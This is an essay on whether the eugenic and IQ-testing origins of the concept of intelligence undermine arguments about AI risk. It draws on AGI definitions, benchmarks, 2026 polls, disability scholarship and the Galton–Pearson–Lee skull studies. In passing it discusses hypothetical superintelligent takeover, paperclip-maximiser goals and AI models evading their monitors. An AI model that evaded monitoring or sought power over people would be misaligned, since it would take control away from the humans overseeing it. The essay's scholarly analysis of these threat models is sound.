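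Even people who want a neutral measure of intelligence have to make value judgements. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind proposed a set of "levels of AGI" to give researchers a common language. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the team left out physical tasks without explaining why, although such tasks are no harder to measure than mental ones. The team also rejected a rival definition partly because it might make AI harder to align with human aims, which may be a good reason but is still a judgement about what matters.

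The question of whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having bears most directly on AI risk. AI risk writers usually treat intelligence as skill at reaching any goal, so they can imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. If intelligence included judging goals, such a machine would not count as very intelligent. But changing the definition would not make the machine safer, because it would still have the ability to outwit people in pursuit of paperclips, and that ability would need another name.

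The disagreement is also about values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see some appeal in machines that can question the goals their designers give them. Many people who worry about losing control of AI would fear a powerful machine that rejected those goals.

### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This covers law, accounting, programming and, if robots count, plumbing. It leaves out unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children or looking after a sick parent, even though the same childcare counts when a nanny is paid to do it.

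Another choice is whether "most" refers to jobs or wages. Suppose an economy has 60 care workers who earn $30,000 each and 40 programmers who earn $150,000 each. A system that outperforms all the programmers but is useless at care work covers 40% of the jobs and 77% of the wages, so it is AGI only if "most" refers to wages. Wages depend partly on how scarce a skill is and how well workers can bargain, so a definition that counts wages gives less weight to people who do necessary work for little money.

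Other definitions use economic tests. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

None of these definitions is a good guide to danger. A program that could break into any computer in the world, but do nothing else, would be dangerous and still fall far short of OpenAI's definition of AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter described what the company hoped to build, and AI risk writers do not need to adopt it.

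### What IQ tests and benchmarks share

Researchers make value judgements when they define intelligence and again when they test for it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find three similarities between IQ tests and AI benchmarks.

The first value judgment is the choice of tasks. SuperGLUE, a benchmark for language understanding, averaged a model's results on eight tasks into one score. Those tasks did not include detecting abusive language, which a later benchmark, HELM, does include. HELM's designers openly chose tasks for their importance to society and listed what they had left out.

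Researchers also have to decide what a good score should predict. A psychologist may want IQ to predict exam results, and an AI developer may want a benchmark to predict how well a model handles customers' questions. A test can predict one outcome well and another badly. A language model that does well on American English may do badly on other varieties, and whether this counts as a serious failure depends on whom the developer means to serve.

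The third similarity is that both kinds of test can be self-fulfilling. If a school gives worse teaching to children with low scores, they will tend to score low again, which makes the first test look accurate. In AI, researchers put their effort into the kinds of model that do well on popular benchmarks, and other kinds fall further behind. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li note that nobody knows how good those other kinds would be with the same investment. This is weak evidence that the field chose badly, however, since neural networks have also proved useful far outside the benchmarks.

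The comparison with mental testing has a limit, which affects how much of the testers' blame extends to AI researchers. A low score can harm a child but not a language model. AI benchmarks can instead harm people when someone uses a system on them that passed the wrong tests.

### Do lists of capabilities escape the objection?

Defenders of the case for AI risk still make value judgements when they list dangerous abilities, as Carlsmith does with tasks that bring power. OpenAI's safety framework tracks whether AI can help with biological weapons, but not whether AI makes it harder for disabled people to get insurance. Both harms matter to the people who suffer them, and the company's staff decided which to track.

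Values also affect how much evidence a company should require, because the worse a mistake would be, the more it should influence the standard of proof. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk. Suppose that delaying a harmless model would cost $100 million and releasing a dangerous one would cause $10 billion of damage. Delay is then better if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. Someone who puts the damage at $1 billion should delay only if the chance is above about 9%, so two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

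But once a company has put an ability on its list, whether a system has that ability is mostly a factual question. For example, whether a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen doesn't depend on the company's values. The capability reply therefore answers the objection that the warnings are only value judgements, but it doesn't answer the objection that somebody chose which warnings to give.

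Defenders can make the same point with "toxic", which is also a thick term. A toxicologist has to decide which animals to protect, which injuries count and how much risk is acceptable. Someone who cared nothing for dogs might never have found out that chocolate is toxic to them in amounts that do people no harm, but it would still make them ill.

Critics can cite thalidomide in reply. In the 1950s its makers thought the drug was remarkably safe, partly because even huge doses did not kill their laboratory animals. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The makers' finding about toxicity was correct, but they had paid too little attention to a different harm. An AI company can make the same mistake if it tests only for the dangers its own staff worry about. This is a good argument for testing for more dangers, though doing so would not make the ones already tested for any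 less serious.

### Cave's five effects

Beyond the claim that definitions contain values, Cave proposes five ways in which the history of "intelligence" may distort how people think about AI. He presents them as lines of enquiry, not as proven effects.

1. **People overrate intelligence.** In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors, including Stuart Russell, wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave replies that people in the eighteenth century would have given much of the credit to hard work and thrift, and that even Galton thought achievement required zeal and hard work as well as ability.
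2. **This keeps people out of the field.** Cave cites an American study which found fewer women and African Americans in academic subjects whose members believe that success takes brilliance.
3. **People expect AI to master nature.** Demis Hassabis has spoken of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, including climate change. Cave worries that this hope makes people less willing to change how they live.
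4. **People worry about the wrong jobs.** Because professionals have long claimed intelligence as their mark, newspapers ask whether AI will replace lawyers, although Cave thinks poor and marginalised people are more likely to suffer from it.
5. **People expect a smarter machine to rule them.** They have absorbed the old argument that superior intellect gives a right to command.

The first effect is somewhat relevant to the case for AI risk. If human power depends on hard work, trust and cooperation as well as cleverness, a clever machine may gain less power than people expect. But a machine can work without getting tired, and many copies of it can cooperate, so counting these qualities does not obviously favour humans.

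The evidence for the second claim is a correlation across academic subjects. It supports the idea that talk of brilliance discourages some people, but it does not show that talk of superintelligence has the same effect. The fourth claim has held up less well than the others. Cave was writing in 2020, before language models could draft contracts or write large programs, and professionals now have more reason to worry.

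The fifth effect is the one that concerns AI risk directly. Cave infers from it that people who justify their position by their intellect would have to either give up that position to a superintelligent machine or admit that intellect never entitled them to it.

### Who fears AI?

If Cave is right about the fifth effect, fear of superintelligence should be strongest among people whose status rests on a claim to superior intellect. On his account, these are mainly affluent white men in the West. He suggests that others might be less concerned because humans who claim to be their superiors already oppress them.

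Polls can test this, and they show that fear of AI is common. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five high-quality American surveys for Our World in Data. The surveys worded their questions differently, but each found more people with a negative view of AI than a positive one. Most of these questions are about AI in general, so they can't distinguish a fear of being ruled by machines from a dislike of chatbots.

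Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned in September 2026 that future AI systems could threaten human survival. White men alone cannot account for that figure. In a sample that CBS News (2026) weighted to represent American adults, 48% were men and 63% were white, so white men are about 30% of the adult population. Even if all of them were concerned, at least 61% of other adults must have been concerned too for the total to reach 73%.

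This rules out the idea that only an elite fears AI. It does not rule out Cave's milder suggestion that the elite fears it more. The best test of that would split the answers to Quinnipiac's question by sex, race and income. Polls on related questions give some indication:

- **Income.** In an April 2026 poll of voters by Fox News, 54% of those in households with an income of at least $100,000 had a favourable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. Richer people could like AI and still fear a superintelligence, but this is not what Cave's account would lead anyone to expect.
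- **Sex.** CBS News found that 77% of men and 79% of women thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to replace human workers. That question concerns jobs and not a takeover. In an earlier American survey about pausing AI development, opposition to a pause was about one and a half times as common among men as among women.
- **Occupation.** Cave singles out computing as a field that prizes brilliance. Yet when YouGov asked in March 2026 whether some technology would end the human race, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned, against 41% of all Americans.

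Race is harder to test because most polls include too few people from minority groups. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, of whom 702 were white, 185 Black and 55 Hispanic. The margin of error for a group of 55 is at least 13 percentage points, so a poll of this size could easily miss a real difference.

Cave's argument also does not easily explain the change over time. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. A belief about natural rulers dating back to Aristotle should not produce a 19-point rise in three years among liberals alone. News and party politics are more likely explanations.

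Comparisons between countries fit his account better. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup study that found people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". But Western countries differ from others in wealth, AI use and colonial past. Comparing Britain with South Korea, which is rich but was a colony, would help separate these explanations.

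Cave could fairly answer that he was explaining who talks most about superintelligence, not what the public thinks. The two can differ a great deal. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of American voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. If most people who expect a disaster don't make it a priority, the people who discuss it most may be those with the time and the audience to do so. That would explain, without appeal to Aristotle, why many of them are affluent white men.

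Quinnipiac University also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. Of those asked, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Cave's account suggests that people outside the elite should be especially likely to choose humans, so breaking down these answers by social group would test it better than breaking down answers about AI concern in general. A more direct test would be to ask the same people whether cleverer people should have more power and whether they fear being ruled by AI. If Cave's explanation is right, people who say yes to the first question should be more likely to say yes to the second.

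### Disability and the worth of minds

Disability scholars are concerned with whom AI's definitions of intelligence demean more than with who fears AI. Quinn (2026) reviews *Disabling Intelligences*, a 2025 book by Rua Williams, who teaches computing at Purdue University. Williams argues that eugenicists divided lives into worthy and unworthy, and that "the project of AI is producing a separation between worthy and unworthy minds". Williams uses the word "metaeugenics" for the pressure people feel to make themselves conform to an approved norm, even when no government compels them.

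Some AI definitions are open to this criticism. The 2025 definition of AGI that takes its list of abilities from psychometrics assigns 10% of the total score to vision and 10% to hearing. A deafblind professor could score at most 80%, but nobody should conclude that she lacked general intelligence. The definition is meant for machines, but its standard is a well-educated adult who evidently can see and hear.

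Williams also describes a "Disability Diversion", in which developers justify a product by its benefits to disabled people without consulting them about what they need. The book also gives examples of lenders whose software discriminates against Black applicants and insurers whose software harms disabled people. These harms are serious, but they don't depend on a theory of intelligence, since an insurer can use a simple formula to refuse claims unfairly.

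Quinn praises the book for cutting through "doomerism" as well as hype. Yet the warning that AI could overpower people doesn't rank people by worth, because such an AI would outmatch a professor and a person with a severe learning disability alike. AI risk writers need something close to Williams's principle. If greater ability gave a mind greater worth, a superintelligence that took over the world might have a right to it. Anyone who thinks the takeover would be a terrible wrong has to believe that people matter for some reason other than their intelligence.

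### Does general intelligence help a species survive?

Because "intelligence" is a term of praise, it also suggests that being intelligent is good for whoever has the trait. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that evolution gives little support for this. Horseshoe crabs and their relatives have lasted for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, small animals with flexible diets tended to survive, and palaeontologists do not list brain size among the traits that helped them. One study found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction today.

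Klotz also describes what he calls the existential risk paradox. He argues that only a generally intelligent species has created threats to its own existence, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. He attributes this to general intelligence itself, and concludes that even an AI with goals its makers approved of might create dangers it could not foresee.

Klotz's argument compares one species, *Homo sapiens*, with a whole group of related crabs, but a group normally lasts far longer than any one species in it. The larger-brained mammals are at risk because they have long pregnancies and few young, so their risk is not evidence about machines. Klotz also has only one generally intelligent species to generalise from, and it has not gone extinct. He accepts that the evidence proves only that the long-term value of intelligence is unknown, not that intelligence is harmful.

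Even if Klotz is right, the case for AI risk still holds, because it depends on what intelligent beings can do to others, not on how long they last. Humans have wiped out many species in a few thousand years, a tiny fraction of the time horseshoe crabs have existed. Klotz's argument also gives people who think intelligence is overrated a reason to fear AGI, which counts against the idea that this fear must come from admiring intelligence too much.

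### Three remedies

Gebru and Torres make the most drastic proposal, which is to build only systems for defined tasks. This would remove much of the danger AI risk writers describe, since a program that only reads X-rays has little opportunity to plan a takeover. Some danger would remain, because a system built only for hacking also has a well-defined task. The proposal would also mean giving up the general-purpose models that people now use for many purposes, including homework and medical research.

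Companies could instead drop AGI as a goal and keep building general-purpose systems. They would aim for particular results, such as better diagnoses, and judge their success by those. They would not have to ask how close a machine is to the human mind, a question that depends on many disputed choices. But a model trained for a hundred useful purposes might acquire the same dangerous abilities as one trained to be AGI, so the change might make little difference to safety.

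Cave's remedy is to keep the word "intelligence" and be open about the values it carries. This is the easiest remedy to carry out, and HELM's designers have shown how to do it in a benchmark. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that openness is enough. They cite research on the United Nations' climate panel, where 89% of government comments on one summary came from developed countries. Publishing the reasons for each choice does not help people who lack the expertise to propose a different one. They therefore want the people AI affects to help decide which kinds of AI are worth building, for example through citizens' assemblies.

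Critics who regard talk of extinction as a distraction may not like what such assemblies decide. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. An assembly might add discrimination and unpaid care to the list of concerns but would probably keep human survival on it.

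## What the origin of an idea shows about its truth

Premise 4 of the charge is that an idea's hereditarian origin discredits any claim built on that idea. Even if the critics are right about the whole history, that history may not count against the warnings about AI, because people can have bad reasons for believing something true.

### The genetic fallacy

The Greek philosopher Xenophanes made fun of people who thought the gods looked human. If horses could paint, he wrote, they would paint gods that looked like horses. Amia Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, uses this as an early example of a critical genealogy, an account of where a belief came from that seems to cast doubt on it. Xenophanes traced the belief to vanity, and most readers feel that he damaged it. But his account is compatible with gods who really do look human. Anyone who concludes from a belief's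 origin alone that it is false commits the genetic fallacy. ("Genetic" here refers to genesis and has nothing to do with genes.)

The philosophers Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934 for the mistake of judging an idea's truth by its origin. In 1933, Hans Reichenbach had just lost his university post in Berlin and was writing a book that distinguished how people discover a theory from how they justify it. Srinivasan reports that he was apparently answering the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. Defenders of AI risk arguments can use the same distinction to answer a charge of racism.

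The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* argues that, by Torres's reasoning, anyone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be a eugenicist too. This is a fair reply to premise 4 as stated. But Torres also accuses influential people in these movements of holding eugenic attitudes now. Pointing out the genetic fallacy doesn't answer that accusation, because it is about their present views.

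### When origin does matter

Suppose a woman believes her office is at 20°C because the thermometer reads 20. Then she discovers that someone glued the needle in place years ago. The office may still be at 20°C, but the thermometer would have read 20 at any temperature, so she has lost her reason to believe it is. If a second, working thermometer also reads 20, she can keep her belief.

A good debunking argument works in the same way. Applied to AI risk, its strongest form is:

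1. People believe that a superintelligence could overpower humanity only because they absorbed a tradition that ranks people by intelligence.
2. That tradition would have led them to this belief whether or not it was true.
3. They have no support for the belief apart from the tradition.
4. A belief that someone holds in this way is unjustified.
5. So their belief is unjustified.

Even if every step is right, the argument doesn't show that the belief is false. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and then an expert asserts it. If experts of this kind assert 80% of the true claims they consider and 20% of the false ones, the reader should raise the chance to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If she then learns that this expert would have asserted the claim whether or not it was true, she should go back to 30%, but she has no reason to go lower.

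Steps 1 and 3 are factual claims, and both look doubtful. Turing and Wiener worried about machines without relying on mental tests, and later writers have given reasons that do not mention intelligence. Philosophers mostly argue about step 4. Srinivasan thinks its best defence is a principle called safety, which holds that a belief counts as knowledge only if the method behind it could not easily have produced a false one. Under this principle, a belief formed by wishful thinking is not knowledge, even if it turns out to be true.

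She finds two problems with using safety to debunk a belief. One is that people can describe the same method in different ways. A critic tells a feminist that she would think differently if she had gone to a different school, so her method must be to believe what she was taught. The feminist answers that her method is to reflect on women's experiences. Each description assumes an answer about whether her beliefs are well founded. Similarly, a critic may say that an AI researcher believes whatever clever people on a mailing list believed in the 1990s, while the researcher says he followed an argument about what companies have an incentive to build. Choosing between these descriptions requires examining the argument, which the debunking was supposed to make unnecessary.

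The safety principle may also undermine itself. Philosophers who trained at Oxford in recent years are much more likely than others to accept it, so belief in the principle, too, depends on an accident of education. Srinivasan concludes, as the philosopher Roger White did in 2010, that nobody has found a sound general way to infer that a belief isn't knowledge from the fact that its origin is unreliable.

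This still leaves room for particular cases like the glued thermometer, where anyone can check the fault without first settling the temperature. It also matters whether new evidence could change people's minds. Srinivasan gives the example of William Paley, who believed that God had designed living things and died four years before Darwin's birth. Paley was unlucky in when he lived, but Darwin's evidence would probably have changed his mind. She contrasts his case with an argument between a Christian and a Hindu, where more evidence is unlikely to persuade either of them. Much of the dispute about AI is like Paley's case. People can find out whether a model can evade its monitors, and once they do, it matters little why anyone first suspected that it could.

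### Correlation and racial rank

Knowing who promoted an idea is a poor guide to whether it is true, because the same small circle of eugenicists promoted two ideas that fared very differently when people tested them. Galton developed correlation and also regression, the standard method for predicting one quantity from another. The usual correlation coefficient is named after his follower Karl Pearson. According to Santa Rosa Junior College's *Francis Galton*, Pearson became Britain's first professor of eugenics in 1911 and said the country could improve itself "by way of war with inferior races". Logan, in *Incorporating Anti-Racist Work into Statistics Courses*, says racist ideals drove some of the major innovations in statistics. University College London removed both men's names from its buildings in 2020, but removing their influence from statistics itself is much less straightforward,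 according to Nautilus' *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics*.

A bad origin is not enough to discredit an idea. Anyone can check the mathematics of correlation, for example, and it holds whatever Galton wanted it for. Take two measurements, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, and call their correlation r. Their sum has a variance of 2 + 2r, and their difference has a variance of 2 − 2r. A variance can't be negative, so r must lie between −1 and 1. *The Eugenics History of Statistics* likewise calls the statistical methods mathematically sound and points to their use in medicine and agriculture.

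The methods also work on subjects unrelated to heredity. MacTutor's *Extracts from Alice Lee's papers* records that in 1897 Pearson and his assistant Alice Lee applied correlation to barometer readings from weather stations around the British Isles, hoping to improve forecasts. In the same year they used it to compare the bodies of what they called civilised and uncivilised races. The arithmetic was equally valid in both papers, but it did not justify those labels.

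The claim that races have an inborn order of intelligence, which predates eugenics, held up much worse. Its supporters had long relied on skull measurements. Cave writes that this project had failed on the facts by the mid-nineteenth century, but according to MacTutor's *Alice Elizabeth Lee*, most experts around 1900 still believed that skull capacity was closely related to intellect. A historian quoted in Smithsonian Magazine says that men's larger average brain size seemed to justify their higher social status.

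Lee set out to disprove the theory in her doctoral thesis. She ranked eminent men by skull capacity to show that the ablest did not always have the largest skulls. One of her examiners, the anatomist Sir William Turner, ranked near the bottom, and according to MacTutor he made serious and unfounded accusations about the thesis. Galton eventually had to settle the dispute, and Lee got her doctorate in 1901. Google Arts & Culture quotes her conclusion that there was "certainly no marked correlation between skull capacity and intellectual ability".

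Lee, Lewenz and Pearson reached the same conclusion with more data in *On the Correlation of the Mental and Physical Characters in Man* (1903). Among about a thousand Cambridge graduates, having an honours rather than an ordinary degree correlated with head length at 0.086 and with head breadth at 0.045. Each accounted for less than 1% of the variance. A critic suggested dividing head size by body height, but this made both correlations slightly smaller. Among 2,005 schoolboys, the correlation between intelligence and head height was 0.016, too small to distinguish from chance. Another critic blamed careless measurement. Lee and colleagues answered that careless measurement would also have hidden the resemblance between brothers' heads, which was strong.

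These were English samples, so they included no comparison between races. Modern brain-scan studies also find a modest correlation between brain volume and IQ, larger than any in Lee's data. But the people who ranked races by their skulls relied on head size being a good guide to intelligence, and Pearson's own figures showed that it was not. Later attempts to rank races by IQ failed because heritability within groups cannot explain a gap between them.

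Pearson put his name to skull results that undercut the main evidence for his belief in inferior races, yet he kept the belief. This supports a debunking argument better than the fact that he was a eugenicist, because a belief that someone keeps after losing the main evidence for it probably never depended on that evidence.

Defenders of race science also appeal to the difference between a finding and its origins or uses. *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science* (2024) describes how, after a mass shooter in Buffalo cited such research in his manifesto, Woodley of Menie and colleagues compared their critics to people demanding that chemistry be outlawed. They are right that a murderer citing a finding does not refute it. But race scientists have no result comparable to a reaction that chemists can repeat in any laboratory.

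### Three questions for an inherited idea

The contrast between correlation and racial rank suggests what to ask about any idea with a bad history:

1. Does it have support apart from its source?
2. Have people who did not share the founders' aims tested it?
3. Does the disputed part do any work in the present argument?

Correlation, unlike the ranking of races, has plenty of support apart from Galton, and millions of people with no interest in eugenics have tested it. It also matters which part of an idea an argument uses, because people often borrow only part, as the Microsoft team did when it took a definition of intelligence from a hereditarian.

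The scale of intelligence that runs from a mouse to Einstein is the weakest way of comparing humans with machines. It has some independent support as a way of ranking language models, since new models usually beat old ones at almost everything, but nobody has a measurement that places both an octopus and a person on it. Outsiders have tested parts of the idea, with mixed results, and the prediction that AI would pass quickly through the human range was wrong.

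Some AI researchers also inherited assumptions from psychology without testing them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a group that used factor analysis to look for g in machines and took for granted the disputed claim that g explains human intelligence. They similarly criticize the AI researcher François Chollet for assuming that a measure of intelligence should use tasks within "the human experience". The disputed part of the line, the small distance between the village idiot and Einstein, matters only to the argument that AI would cross the human range quickly.

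The charge is weaker against definitions based on dominance. A definition doesn't need evidence in the way a factual claim does, and anyone can check the logic of "at least as good at everything and better at something". Leike and Hutter's proof was a serious test of such definitions, and because of it anyone who uses dominance has to list the tasks that count. An old prejudice could influence that choice. If the list included only tasks that professors value, a machine might look superior because the list left out what other people do well. Critics can check for this by adding the missing tasks and seeing whether the machine still dominates. Dominance definitions don't depend on ranking one human above another, which is the part that descends from IQ research.

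Capability-based arguments have the most support that doesn't depend on an intellectual tradition. They don't rely on any claim about heredity or IQ, and an evaluator doesn't need a theory of intelligence to test whether a model can break into a computer. The testing is less independent than it could be, for reasons unrelated to eugenics. Many evaluators work for AI companies or chose the job because they were already worried, and outsiders cannot always see the evidence.

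AI risk arguments are weakest in their probability estimates. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, starts from the observation that most of what people believe comes from the word of others. A reader who can't check a forecaster's probabilities has to trust the forecaster, so it matters how the forecaster arrived at them. If the reader suspects bias, the reasonable response is to discount the estimate. For example, halving any one of the probabilities in Carlsmith's argument would cut his original estimate of catastrophe from about 5% to 2.5%, which many people would still find alarming.

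### What a history can show without refuting anything

Critics can accept all this and reply that they never meant to refute anything. Cave says he is asking what people have used the concept of intelligence for, not what intelligence is. DAIR presents Gebru and Torres's paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal. A goal isn't true or false, so asking where it came from isn't a genetic fallacy. Someone who learns that she wants AGI only because the people around her do may reasonably want it less.

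Srinivasan defends this kind of history with a political example. The historian Samuel Moyn argues that talk of human rights spread from the 1970s partly because it helped Western governments justify intervening abroad. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that this is like blaming justice or mercy for not having changed the world enough. Srinivasan replies that Moyn is explaining why the idea spread, not blaming it, and that he could be right even if everything people say about human rights is true. Prescott-Couch (2023), in *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, also argues that history can help people judge the value of a belief or an institution. A critic of AI companies can similarly ask whether talk of superintelligence spreads because it helps them raise money. Showing that it does would take separate evidence, since an idea can be useful to a company without spreading for that reason.

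An idea's history can also show where to look for mistakes. The researchers who ranked people by skull size mostly belonged to the groups ranked highest, and they had little reason to doubt the method. Lee, who belonged to a group ranked lower, checked it. Srinivasan suggests that people disadvantaged by a hierarchy may notice things about it that others miss. If she is right, AI companies that ask only their own staff to list dangerous abilities should expect gaps in the list. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Science, Value and Future Intelligence* adds that values hidden in a scientific theory can gain the authority of science, which makes them harder to challenge.

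History also shows that a mistake can harm people who had no part in making it. Brigham's retraction came too late for the many Jews from eastern and central Europe whom the new immigration laws kept out of the United States just as the Nazis were gaining power. This is the critics' strongest point, because it gives such people a claim to help decide how much evidence is enough.

The origin of the arguments about AI risk doesn't settle what AI policy should prioritize. If the warnings about superintelligence are exaggerated, they may harm people whose complaints about today's software get less attention as a result. If the warnings are right and governments ignore them, everyone will be harmed, including those people.

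### Motives on both sides

Someone who explains a belief by its believers' motives can have their own beliefs explained the same way. In *AI vs IQ*, Cave writes that he used to be sceptical of the technological singularity, the idea that unimaginably intelligent machines will soon begin a new phase of history, largely because of the quasi-religious awe around it. Awe is a poor guide to whether a forecast is true. By the standard of a debunking argument, his doubts were therefore no better grounded than the enthusiasm he disliked, though his doubts could still have been correct.

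Defenders of race science emphasize their opponents' politics, according to *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science*, and Davis did the same to Gould in 1983. Defenders of AI risk arguments could likewise point out that Torres left the longtermist movement and now attacks it, but a former member may be bitter, well informed or both. A reader who discounts both sides for their motives returns to her starting estimate of the risk and still has to find out what AI systems can do.
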